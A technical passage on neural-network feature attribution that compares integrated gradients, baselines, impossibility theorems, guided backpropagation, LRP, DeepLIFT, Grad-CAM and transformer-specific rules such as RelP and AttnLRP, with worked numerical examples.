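The original case for integrated gradients was that they are unique, not only that they satisfy the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. Later work found gaps in both parts.

The claim about path methods relied on a theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing a project's cost among its users. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that Friedman assumed that costs never fall as demand rises and that no user's share is negative. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so attributions must allow negative scores. Without Friedman's restrictions, methods that use paths that double back also satisfy the axioms.

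For the small function, one such path starts at (0, 0) and ends at (1, 0.5). First x1 rises to 1, which takes the output from 0 to 1. Then x2 rises to 1 and x1 falls back to 0, neither of which changes the output. Next x2 falls to 0.5, which lowers the output to 0.5, and finally x1 rises to 1 again, which brings the output back to 1. The scores are 1.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the negative score makes little sense, since x2 ended above its baseline and raising it never lowers this function.

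Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results with an additional axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline to their input values. They prove that the methods satisfying this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over paths on which no feature reverses direction. The result holds for smooth functions and, under a technical condition, for networks with ReLUs. Integrated gradients is not the only method in this family, since all four attributions from (0, 0) in the table belong to it.

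Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found a different gap in the symmetry argument. The axiom applies only if the two interchangeable features have equal values. In the small function, x1 and x2 are interchangeable but have the values 1 and 0.5, so the axiom allows (1, 0) as well as (2/3, 1/3). A method could follow the straight line when the values are equal and take another path when they differ.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when the input and baseline are converted to different units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. A change of units can turn any input and baseline that differ in every feature into an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. The path must therefore have the same shape for every such input, and symmetry makes that shape a straight line. Integrated gradients is thus the only method that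 follows a single path without reversals and satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

This still allows the Shapley value, which averages many paths. Proportionality is one axiom that excludes it. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, the scores from a zero baseline must be proportional to the features' values. The small function depends only on x1 + x2, so proportionality and completeness give (2/3, 1/3). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn compare this to investors in a common fund, who should share the return in proportion to the money they put in. They admit that this principle seems more sensible for costs and investments than for machine learning.

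Another of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's results starts from simple products, such as x1¹⁰⁰ · x2. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), integrated gradients give 100/101 of the output to x1, because x1 occurs 100 times, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. They call the equal split naive, but setting either feature to zero would eliminate the whole output, which is a good argument for splitting it equally. They think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best. Users still have to choose one, and the axioms are useful for showing what they accept by choosing it.

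### Choosing a baseline

With the baseline (1, 1), integrated gradients give scores of (0, 0) for the small function. The output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to explain. The scores depend on the baseline even when the path is fixed.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. The baseline should also contain no signal, because an image of a microscope with a carefully designed faint perturbation could score zero for "elephant", and the image's features would then affect the attribution. A black image meets this condition for object recognition. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros. No word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors,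 so a zero vector represents the least possible importance.

With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of zero, however the network uses it, because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a model that recognises blackbirds, for which this would hide much of the evidence. They also describe several remedies. A TensorFlow tutorial averages the results from a black and a white baseline. Erion and colleagues object that plain black and white images are unlike the training data. Their method, expected gradients, averages over many training images used as baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues investigated blurred images and random noise as baselines. Xu and colleagues changed the path, starting from a blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpening it.

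With many baselines, the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. For the small function, averaging the results for (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives (1/3, 1/6), which adds up to 1/2. Averaging can also cancel contributions. Suppose a score rises in proportion to a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A mid-grey pixel contributes +0.5 relative to black and −0.5 relative to white, so its average is zero. Averaging over black and white baselines therefore gives black pixels a score but may hide grey ones. Researchers who use training images as baselines are asking why this image scores higher or lower than a typical one. This is often a sensible question, but the answer depends on which images are in the collection. Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should report such choices along with the heatmap.

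### Shifting the input

Kindermans and colleagues objected that gradient times input can give different scores for equivalent models whose inputs differ only by a constant. For example, one model computes 3x, and another receives z = x + 1 and computes 3z − 3. Both give the same output for every x. At x = 1, where z = 2, both output 3, but gradient times input gives a score of 3 for the first model and 6 for the second.

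Recording the data differently doubles the feature's contribution because multiplying by the input amounts to comparing it with zero, and z = 0 corresponds to x = −1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3, and moving it from −1 to 1 raises it by 6, so both scores are correct for their own baselines. Integrated gradients also give 3 and 6 if the user sets the baseline to zero in both models. If the baseline moves with the data, from x = 0 to z = 1, the score is 3 in both, as affine scale invariance requires. The gradient is 3 in both models, since shifting an input does not affect sensitivity.

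Users can misread an attribution when they don't know which baseline the software uses. Engineers often subtract each feature's average value before training, so zero represents an average input rather than an absent one. For such a model, a heatmap of gradient times input compares each pixel with its average value, even if it is captioned as a comparison with a black image.

### What complete attributions cannot tell the user

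Many people use attributions to predict how changing a feature of a particular input would affect the output, but a contribution measured from a baseline can mislead them. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, trained an image classifier on photographs in which every dog and some of the cats had a red marker. A marker like this can lower the logit for "cat" in a complete photograph of a cat but raise it when little else is visible. Suppose the logit is 0 for an empty image, 2 for the marker alone, 3 for the cat alone and 2.5 for both. The marker changes the logit by 2 if it is added first and by −0.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.75. Although this value is positive, removing the marker from the complete photograph would raise the logit from 2.5 to 3.

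Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Suppose someone sees only the attribution for one input and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as one feature varies within a distance δ of its current value. Let p be the probability of a correct answer for the hardest model whose output rises, and q the same probability for the hardest model whose output falls. Tossing a coin gives p + q = 1. If the attribution method is complete and linear, p + q is at most 1, whatever rule the person uses to interpret the scores. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The same limit holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "changes" and "stays constant". Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley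 values, satisfy both conditions.

The proof assumes that the baseline, or at least part of the set of baselines, lies outside the interval in which the feature varies. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that show either behaviour inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

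An example with one feature shows why the theorem is true. Take the input x = 1, the baseline 0 and δ = 0.25. Model A computes f(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.25 at x = 0.75, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at x = 1. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for both models, although A is rising at the input and B is falling. In general, one can choose any behaviour near the input and then adjust the function further away to give the score any desired value. For several features, the proof adds up functions of this kind and uses linearity to set each feature's score separately.

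A feature can also score zero even though the output is sensitive to it. This happens, for example, when a model's output falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0.75 at x = 0.75 and then rises to 1 at x = 1. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. The theorem shows that this conclusion does not follow without further knowledge about the model.

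The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores. In the example, 1 is the correct contribution for both models, because both outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, but integrated gradients and SHAP do satisfy completeness and linearity.

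Although p and q refer to the least favourable models, Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that attributions work better on typical ones. They consider the functions a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and show that for suitable baselines a complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for the slope at x = 1 in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used integrated gradients and SHAP to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually responsive to that feature. Both methods were close to chance in almost all of these tests. For integrated gradients, a baseline of each feature's minimum value generally did better than one of average values, but nobody could have known this beforehand.

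Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on the tabular data, but no method did so on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, and one pixel seldom has much effect on a classifier, so these results are weak evidence about whether a highlighted region matters as a whole. The tabular results are harder to dismiss because the features in that data are quantities a user might want to change.

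Other methods can still answer such questions despite the theorem. For small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds. In the example, it is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, a large response must extend over a range of inputs of some minimum width, so enough random samples will find it. The theorem still applies to complete and linear attributions when this limit is known, because its proof also works with functions that stay within the limit.

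Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many model runs it takes to test whether the output depends on a watermark of ten pixels. They assume that the output changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in the input, and ask whether altering the pixels by 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 runs would detect such a dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this brute-force test is practical only when the user has a few particular features in mind.

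## Backward rules that follow the network's layers

Integrated gradients tre
ats the network as one function and needs its gradient at many points. Other methods leave the forward pass unchanged but replace the chain rule with a different rule at each layer of the backward pass. They usually need only one backward pass, but the result is generally not the derivative of any function, so the meaning of a score depends on the rule that produced it.

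### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

The smallest change to the plain gradient affects only the ReLUs. The plain gradient passes the backward signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus proposed, instead passes the signal only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed, requires both the input and the signal to be positive.

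| Number entering the ReLU | Backward signal | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two modified rules give much cleaner pictures than the gradient, often with crisp outlines of the object. Much of this crispness comes from the image and gives little information about the decision. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) replaced the weights of a classifier's last layer with random numbers. The guided backpropagation map stayed the same, even though the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

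In a network with one hidden layer, the backward pass adds up the weight vectors of the hidden units, each multiplied by that unit's backward signal. Guided backpropagation includes only active units, whose weight vectors point roughly towards the input (ignoring biases), and only positive signals, which never reverse a vector. The sum of these many vectors therefore also points roughly towards the input. The plain gradient also includes negative signals, which reverse some vectors and cancel this effect.

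Suppose the input is (1, 0) and the active units have weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the backward signals for one class are 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 2), which has no component along the input, while guided backpropagation gives (1, 1). If the signals for another class are −1 and 1, the gradient reverses to (0, −2), but guided backpropagation gives (1, −1). Both guided maps have the same component along the input. In a layer with thousands of units, the remaining components largely average out.

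Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove that for a network with one hidden layer of enough random units, the attribution map is approximately a scaled copy of the input. Their proof assumes that the random weights have no preferred direction. They report that Nie and colleagues showed in 2018 that guided backpropagation partly recovers the input, under the narrower assumption that the weights are normally distributed.

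Training makes the recovery less complete. In a trained VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, Zheng and colleagues found that the map for a photograph of a bird kept the bird's edges but lost the leaves and branches behind it, which did not activate units in the higher layers. They conclude that such maps show the information a model uses, and that people should not read them as scores. The maps depend on what activates the network, but this doesn't mean they show what affects a particular logit, because a unit can be active without affecting the logit much, and guided backpropagation discards the units that lower it.

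Deconvolution does not use information about which ReLUs were active, so in a network with only linear steps and ReLUs, its map would be the same for every image. The map depends on the image through max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values. On the backward pass, these layers return the signal to the position of that value, which restores some of the image's layout.

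### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes the linear steps as well. It takes the logit as the relevance of the output and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the input. All the relevance that flows into a neuron flows out again, a property called conservation, which Samek and colleagues compare to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits.

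The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to the neuron's sum. If a_j is the activation of unit j, w_jk is its weight to neuron k, and R_k is the relevance of neuron k, then

R_j = Σ_k (a_j · w_jk / z_k) · R_k,

where z_k is the sum of all the contributions to neuron k, including its bias. The bias takes a share like any other contribution, but has no units below it to pass the share to. The scores of the inputs therefore add up to the logit only if the biases absorb nothing overall.

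The main alternatives change the proportions:

- The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to z_k, with the same sign as z_k. This prevents division by numbers close to zero, but some relevance disappears.
- The gamma rule increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ, in both the numerator and the denominator, so positive contributions count for more.
- The positive-only rule, also called the z⁺-rule, ignores negative contributions altogether.

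If a neuron has inputs (1, 2), weights (2, −0.5), no bias and a relevance of 1, its inputs contribute 2 and −1, which add up to 1. The basic rule gives them scores of (2, −1). The gamma rule with γ = 1 changes the contributions to 4 and −1, and dividing by their sum of 3 gives (4/3, −1/3). The positive-only rule gives (1, 0). All three pairs of scores add up to 1, as conservation requires. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.25 gives (1.6, −0.8), which adds up to 0.8.

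The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight is −0.95, the inputs contribute 2 and −1.9, the sum is 0.1, and the basic rule gives scores of (20, −19). The gamma rule gives about (1.9, −0.9), and the positive-only rule still gives (1, 0). The positive-only rule is stable here, but its scores would be the same if the second input contributed nothing.

The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. It multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, with α − β = 1 to preserve the total. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that this rule is the same as excitation backpropagation. Results listed under these three names in a comparison of methods are therefore not independent evidence.

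### Deep Taylor decomposition

A proportional split is only one of many plausible ways to divide relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition justifies some of the rules by applying a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slopes at a nearby point, to each neuron separately. As Samek and colleagues describe it, the method first treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it, usually the neuron's activation multiplied by a constant. One then chooses a root point, a set of activations at which this function is zero, to serve as the neuron's baseline. Each input's score is the slope with respect to that input multiplied by the input's distance from the root point.

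For the neuron above, with weights (2, −0.5), any point where 2a₁ = 0.5a₂ is a root. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) lists the choices of root point behind the common rules. Applied to the inputs (1, 2), they give these results:

| Rule | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | (1/3, 4/3) | (4/3, −1/3) |
| Positive-only | (1/2, 2) | (1, 0) |
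| Nearest root | (0.53, 2.12) | (0.94, 0.06) |

In each row, an input's score is its value minus its root value, multiplied by its slope. In the positive-only row, the first input is 1/2 above its root value and has a slope of 2, so it scores 1. The second input equals its root value, so it scores 0. As γ grows, the gamma rule's root point moves towards that of the positive-only rule.

The theory only partly determines which root to choose. ReLU activations cannot be negative, so the root should not be negative either, and the positive-only rule guarantees this. The basic rule uses zero, which is a root of this neuron but usually not of a neuron with a bias. The table contains four valid root points for the same neuron, and the second input scores −1, −1/3, 0 or 0.06 depending on which one the user chooses. According to *Playing the Network Backward*, deep Taylor decomposition also did not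 derive the general alpha-beta rule.

In practice, people use different rules in different layers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tests a typical mixture: the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, and a special rule in the first layer. Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and a network may stack a dozen or more of them, so noise builds up there. The gamma rule suppresses this noise by favoring positive contributions. Near the output, the network separates the classes, and the epsilon rule preserves more of the difference between them because it keeps negative contributions. The first layer needs its own rule because its inputs are pixels, which have a lowest and a highest possible value and do not come from a ReLU.

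The mixture works well enough to be popular, and LRP is fast. In a comparison on VGG-16, Samek and colleagues produced 204 LRP explanations a second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients with 25 gradient evaluations per image and 2.4 for occlusion. But the user has to choose a rule for every layer and a value for each γ and ε, and each kind of layer needs a suitable rule. Attention layers in transformers, for example, need their own.

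### DeepLIFT's rescale rule

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, keeps the idea of a backward pass but measures contributions from a baseline input. It runs the network on both the baseline and the actual input and records every activation. The rescale rule then replaces the slope of each ReLU with a ratio of changes,

m = (ReLU(u) − ReLU(u′)) / (u − u′),

where u is the number entering the ReLU for the actual input and u′ is the number entering it for the baseline. Apart from this replacement, the backward pass is the same as for the gradient. Multiplying the result by each input's change from the baseline gives the scores.

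In the small function f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the number entering the ReLU is 1 at the baseline (0, 0) and −0.5 at the input (1, 0.5). The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0 while its input falls by 1.5, so m = 2/3. Both weights on the path from each input to the output are −1, and their product is 1. The scores are therefore 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 and 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. DeepLIFT handles saturation because it compares values at the baseline and the input instead of using the slope at the input.

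Integrated gradients gave the same answer because the ratio m is the average slope of the ReLU along a straight line. With more layers, the two methods can differ. Take ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) + x2 − 1), with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), where the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT calculates an average slope of 1/2 for each ReLU and multiplies these averages along the path from x1, which gives scores of (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients multiply the slopes at each point on the straight line first and then average the results. The gradient is zero until the last third of the line, where both ReLUs are active, so the scores are (2/3, 1/3). DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients need dozens. Sarpong and Commey state that the two methods converge when the change in the input is small.

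### How much LRP differs from the gradient

LRP gives a different result for the small function at (1, 0.5). The hidden unit is inactive, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output neuron's bias. The basic rule assigns all the relevance to that bias, so the hidden unit gets none and the inputs score (0, 0). The gamma, epsilon and positive-only rules give the same scores, because an inactive unit contributes nothing whatever the weights are. These scores describe the final sum accurately, but they do not credit the inputs for switching the hidden unit off.

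At (0.6, 0.3), where the output is 0.9, the hidden unit has an activation of 0.1 and contributes −0.1 to the output. The basic rule gives it a relevance of −0.1. The unit receives 1 from its bias, −0.6 from x1 and −0.3 from x2, so x1 scores 0.6 and x2 scores 0.3. Gradient times input gives the same scores as the basic rule at both points.

Ancona and colleagues showed that several methods are modified gradients that differ only in the factor they use at each nonlinear step. Gradient times input uses the slope, the basic rule of LRP uses the ratio of the step's output to its input, and DeepLIFT's rescale rule uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. For a ReLU, the slope and the output-to-input ratio are both 1 when the unit is active and both 0 when it is inactive. The basic rule is therefore identical to gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear steps are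 ReLUs, and the epsilon rule approaches the same result as ε shrinks. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that the alpha-beta rule does not fit this scheme.

If the network also has no biases and the baseline is zero, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same scores as the other two methods, although all four have different motivations. The inputs to the ReLUs are then all zero at the baseline, so DeepLIFT's ratio of changes reduces to the ratio of output to input. Samek and colleagues show that the gradient of such a network is constant along the line from zero to the input, so the average gradient used by integrated gradients equals the gradient at the input.

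These equivalences help test the claim that LRP avoids the problems of gradients. Samek and colleagues argue that LRP deals with shattered gradients because the gamma rule amounts to a smoothed chain rule, built into a single backward pass. But when γ is zero, the smoothed rule is the ordinary chain rule, so in ReLU networks the basic rule is as noisy and as prone to saturation as the gradient, and any improvement must come from the other rules. This depends on the nonlinear step. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1, the slope at 3 is about 0.01 but the ratio of output to input is about 0.33, so in a tanh network even the basic rule is much less affected by saturation.

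The gamma rule does reduce noise, and Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, calculate by how much. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1, and c is the ratio of its total negative contributions to its total positive ones, ignoring signs. The absolute values of the scores it passes down then add up to

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ).

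For the neuron with contributions 2 and −1, c is 0.5, so the total is 3 under the basic rule and 5/3 with γ = 1. If every layer has this same c, the total after ten layers can grow by a factor of at most 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) under the basic rule and about 165 with γ = 1. It never grows under the positive-only rule. These are upper limits, and real networks may be far below them, but they show why a modest preference for positive contributions cleans up a heatmap so effectively.

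### Heatmaps that ignore the later layers

The positive-only rule removes information about the class as well as noise. A heatmap for "cat" should differ from one for "dog", and the difference has to come from the later layers, where the two logits separate. Sixt and colleagues showed that rules which pass back only positive shares gradually erase this difference.

In a network with two units per layer, a backward rule might send three quarters of each unit's relevance to the unit directly below and one quarter to that unit's neighbour. If one class starts with relevance (1, 0), it has (0.75, 0.25) after one layer, (0.625, 0.375) after two and about (0.5005, 0.4995) after ten. A class that starts with (0, 1) has almost the same relevance after ten layers, about (0.4995, 0.5005). Because the shares are never negative, each layer can only mix the relevance further.

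A rule with negative shares keeps the classes apart, but it also enlarges small fluctuations, which is the problem the positive-only rule was meant to solve. If each unit sends 2 times its relevance to the unit below and −1 times its relevance to that unit's neighbour, the starting point (1, 0) becomes (2, −1) and then (5, −4), while (0, 1) becomes (−1, 2) and then (−4, 5). Relevance is conserved in both examples.

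In general, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a product of many matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector it multiplies into a multiple of the same vector. In the limit, the later layers can change only the overall strength of the heatmap. Convolutions slow this convergence because each unit shares relevance only with nearby positions.

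To test whether this happens in networks of ordinary depth, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers and passed it back, then repeated this with different random numbers. They compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For the positive-only rule, the median was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network. They also compared heatmaps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class on 200 ImageNet photographs. The two maps were almost identical for the affected methods. For the other methods, the structural similarity between the maps, which is 1 for identical images, was between 0.4 and 0.8.

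The affected methods include deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 also converges, even though it allows some negative shares. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by a matching estimate of the signal in the data. It converges too, but the evidence for this is mainly experimental. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution also fail, but the theorem does not cover them because their extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear.

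The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule do not converge, and neither do methods such as LIME that use only the model's inputs and outputs. Apart from basic LRP, which the researchers count as a gradient method, DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward pass that did not converge. It keeps positive and negative relevance in separate streams, but a negative weight moves relevance from one stream to the other. When the researchers blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that negative relevance prevents convergence.

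Combining rules helps only partly. With the basic rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule in its convolutional layers, the class could affect the heatmap's strength in each region, but not which details it highlighted there. In ResNet-50, the heatmaps still converged because the last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few of them are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

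This may explain why *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* finds that LRP localises well at high values of γ, and even with the positive-only rule. Its test places several images of different classes in a grid, and the heatmap should fall on the right one. A heatmap can fall on the right image and still show the same outlines within it for every class.

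Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, replied to part of this criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They object to ranking methods by how much randomising the network's later layers changes their heatmaps. A noisy method does well on this test because two noisy maps rarely resemble each other. Randomising the later layers also leaves much of the computation intact. Earlier layers still ignore some parts of the image, skip connections carry activations past the randomised weights, and strongly active regions usually remain influential. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same. They also report that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants were better than gradient methods at identifying regions whose removal lowered the model's output.

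These are sound objections to a ranking, but they do not refute the mathematical argument. Comparing heatmaps for two classes involves no randomised weights, so neither skip connections nor surviving activations can explain why the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same. Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should affect an explanation, and would keep randomisation as a yes-or-no test. Removing important regions is also a weak check on class sensitivity if each photograph contains one main object, since any method that finds the object will do well.

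Zheng and colleagues question the details of both accounts. When they removed most of the weights in the later layers instead of randomising them, the guided and positive-only maps lost much of their content, so the maps are insensitive to random weights but not to every change. They also passed back only the weakest tenth of the active units in a high layer and got nearly the same map as from the strongest tenth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large activations keep the maps stable. *Playing the Network Backward* adds that the paths along which LRP sends relevance can differ clearly between a trained and a randomised network even when the heatmaps look alike. Some information about the later layers may therefore survive the backward pass but be lost when the scores are summed at the pixels, though this does little to help someone who sees only the heatmap.

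Montavon and Müller, who both worked on the original LRP method, have since examined the trade-off with Maess and other colleagues in the 2025 spectral analysis. They acknowledge the collapse towards rank 1 and find that, in VGG-16, raising γ makes heatmaps less noisy but also less specific to the class. The maps were noisy at γ = 0.005, and smooth but barely different between classes at 0.3. The best setting depended on the criterion. Their own measure, which combines both properties, was highest at 0.04, while a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels gave its best result at 0.3.

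Another remedy is to explain how a class compares with the others instead of explaining its logit alone. In an example from Samek and colleagues, a photograph contains a car and a locomotive, and an LRP heatmap for the logit "passenger car" marks both as positive. When they explained the log-odds of "passenger car" against all other classes, the locomotive became negative. This restores some of the missing contrast. Sixt and colleagues warn, however, that subtracting one heatmap from another does not fix convergence. If the two maps have the same shape, only small discrepancies remain after the subtraction.

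### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) avoids most of these difficulties by going back only as far as the last convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of channels, each of which is a small grid of activations that records how strongly one feature is present at each position. Grad-CAM differentiates the logit with respect to these activations and averages the derivatives over all positions in a channel, which gives the channel a weight. It then adds up the channels, multiplied by their weights, and applies a ReLU to keep only the positions that support the class:

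map(p) = ReLU(Σ_k w_k · A_k(p)), where w_k is the average of ∂y/∂A_k(p) over all positions p.

Here A_k(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and y is the logit. The program then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

The map is coarse because it has only one value for each position in the layer's grid. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 positions, so for a 224 by 224 pixel image each value covers a 32 by 32 pixel square. The blobs in published Grad-CAM pictures look smooth because the map has been enlarged, and their outlines contain no detail finer than the grid. Their location is also approximate, since a unit in the last layer responds to a region of the image much larger than its own square. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their features are simpler and further from the decision. Zheng and colleagues cite work by Rebuffi and colleagues on why Grad-CAM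 gives meaningful results only at the final convolutional layer.

A less obvious problem is that averaging the derivatives can make Grad-CAM highlight a position that doesn't affect the logit. Suppose there is one channel with two positions, where the activations are 1 and 3, and the logit is twice the first activation. The derivatives are 2 and 0, so the channel's weight is their average, 1. The Grad-CAM map is therefore (1, 3), which is largest at the second position even though the logit doesn't depend on it.

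HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own derivative before summing over the channels. In the example, it gives (2, 0), which is correct and sums to the logit.

Whether averaging the derivatives matters depends on the architecture. ResNet-50 averages each channel over all positions and then applies a single linear layer, so every position in a channel has the same derivative. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map, apart from its scale and any treatment of negative values. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, and these can weight the same feature differently at different positions. In such a network, Grad-CAM may highlight a place where a feature is present but does not count towards the class.

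## Attribution in transformers and language models

The backward rules for image classifiers assume that each unit adds up weighted activations and then applies a simple nonlinear step. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by one another and divide them by their overall size. Because the rules were made for sums, it isn't obvious how they should split credit between activations that are multiplied together.

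### Products and divisions

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each one by a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. Each layer computes updates from these vectors and adds them to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. A layer has two main parts, each preceded by a normalisation step that divides the vector by its overall size. The first part, attention, moves information between positions. In a model that generates text, its output at each position is a weighted average of "value" vectors from that position and earlier ones. To get the weights, the model takes the dot product of the receiving position's "query" vector with each source position's "key" vector and applies a softmax to the results. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. In many recent models, it multiplies two branches together,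 one of which acts as a gate.

Gradient times input counts a product twice. If y = a·b, with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6 and the derivatives are 3 and 2. Each factor therefore scores 6, and the total is 12.

Normalisation has the opposite effect. For example, let y = x1/√(x1² + x2²) at the input (3, 4). Scaling both inputs by the same positive factor leaves y unchanged, so their gradient × input scores must cancel. The scores are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero, although y is 0.6. A language model repeats these operations in dozens of layers, so the errors can compound.

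### RelP and AttnLRP

The usual remedy is to treat part of each operation as a constant during the backward pass, so the rest behaves like an ordinary weighted sum. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) collects a set of such rules for transformers, most of them from earlier work on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

| Operation | What the backward pass does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
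| Normalisation | Holds the divisor constant | In the example, x1 scores 0.6 and x2 scores 0 |
| Attention | Holds the attention weights constant | Only the values receive relevance |
| Product with a gate | Halves the gradient | In the example, a and b score 3 each |
| GELU or SiLU, smooth relatives of the ReLU | Holds the ratio of output to input constant | Relevance passes through unchanged |
| Linear step | Applies the basic, epsilon or gamma rule | As in other networks |

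The forward pass stays the same. The programmer marks certain quantities as constants, runs ordinary backpropagation and multiplies the result by the activations.

The rule for smooth activation functions matters because their slope can be zero where their output is not. SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. At an input of about −1.28, its slope is zero, so no gradient passes through, but its output is −0.28 and the ratio of output to input is 0.22. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions of LRP for transformers used special rules only inside attention and did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs.

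Holding the attention weights constant gives a token no credit for determining which positions the model attends to, which it may do without supplying any of the information that attention then moves. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, lets relevance flow through the softmax to the queries and keys. It can't assign this relevance by the ratio of output to input, because a softmax gives positive weights even when all its input scores are zero. Instead, it approximates the softmax as its slope at the actual scores, multiplied by those scores, plus a constant. For example, if two positions have scores of 1 and 0, the first gets an attention weight of 0.73. The slope with respect to its score is 0.20, so the approximation credits 0.20 of the weight to the score and the remaining 0.53 to the constant.

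The constant absorbs relevance, as a bias does, so AttnLRP does not conserve relevance exactly. It also passes little relevance to the queries and keys when one attention weight is close to 1, because the softmax is then nearly flat. In practice, AttnLRP takes as little compute as RelP. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements a close variant in a single backward pass, multiplying the input by a gradient computed with modified backward steps at nonlinearities, attention and normalisation.

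### Attribution patching

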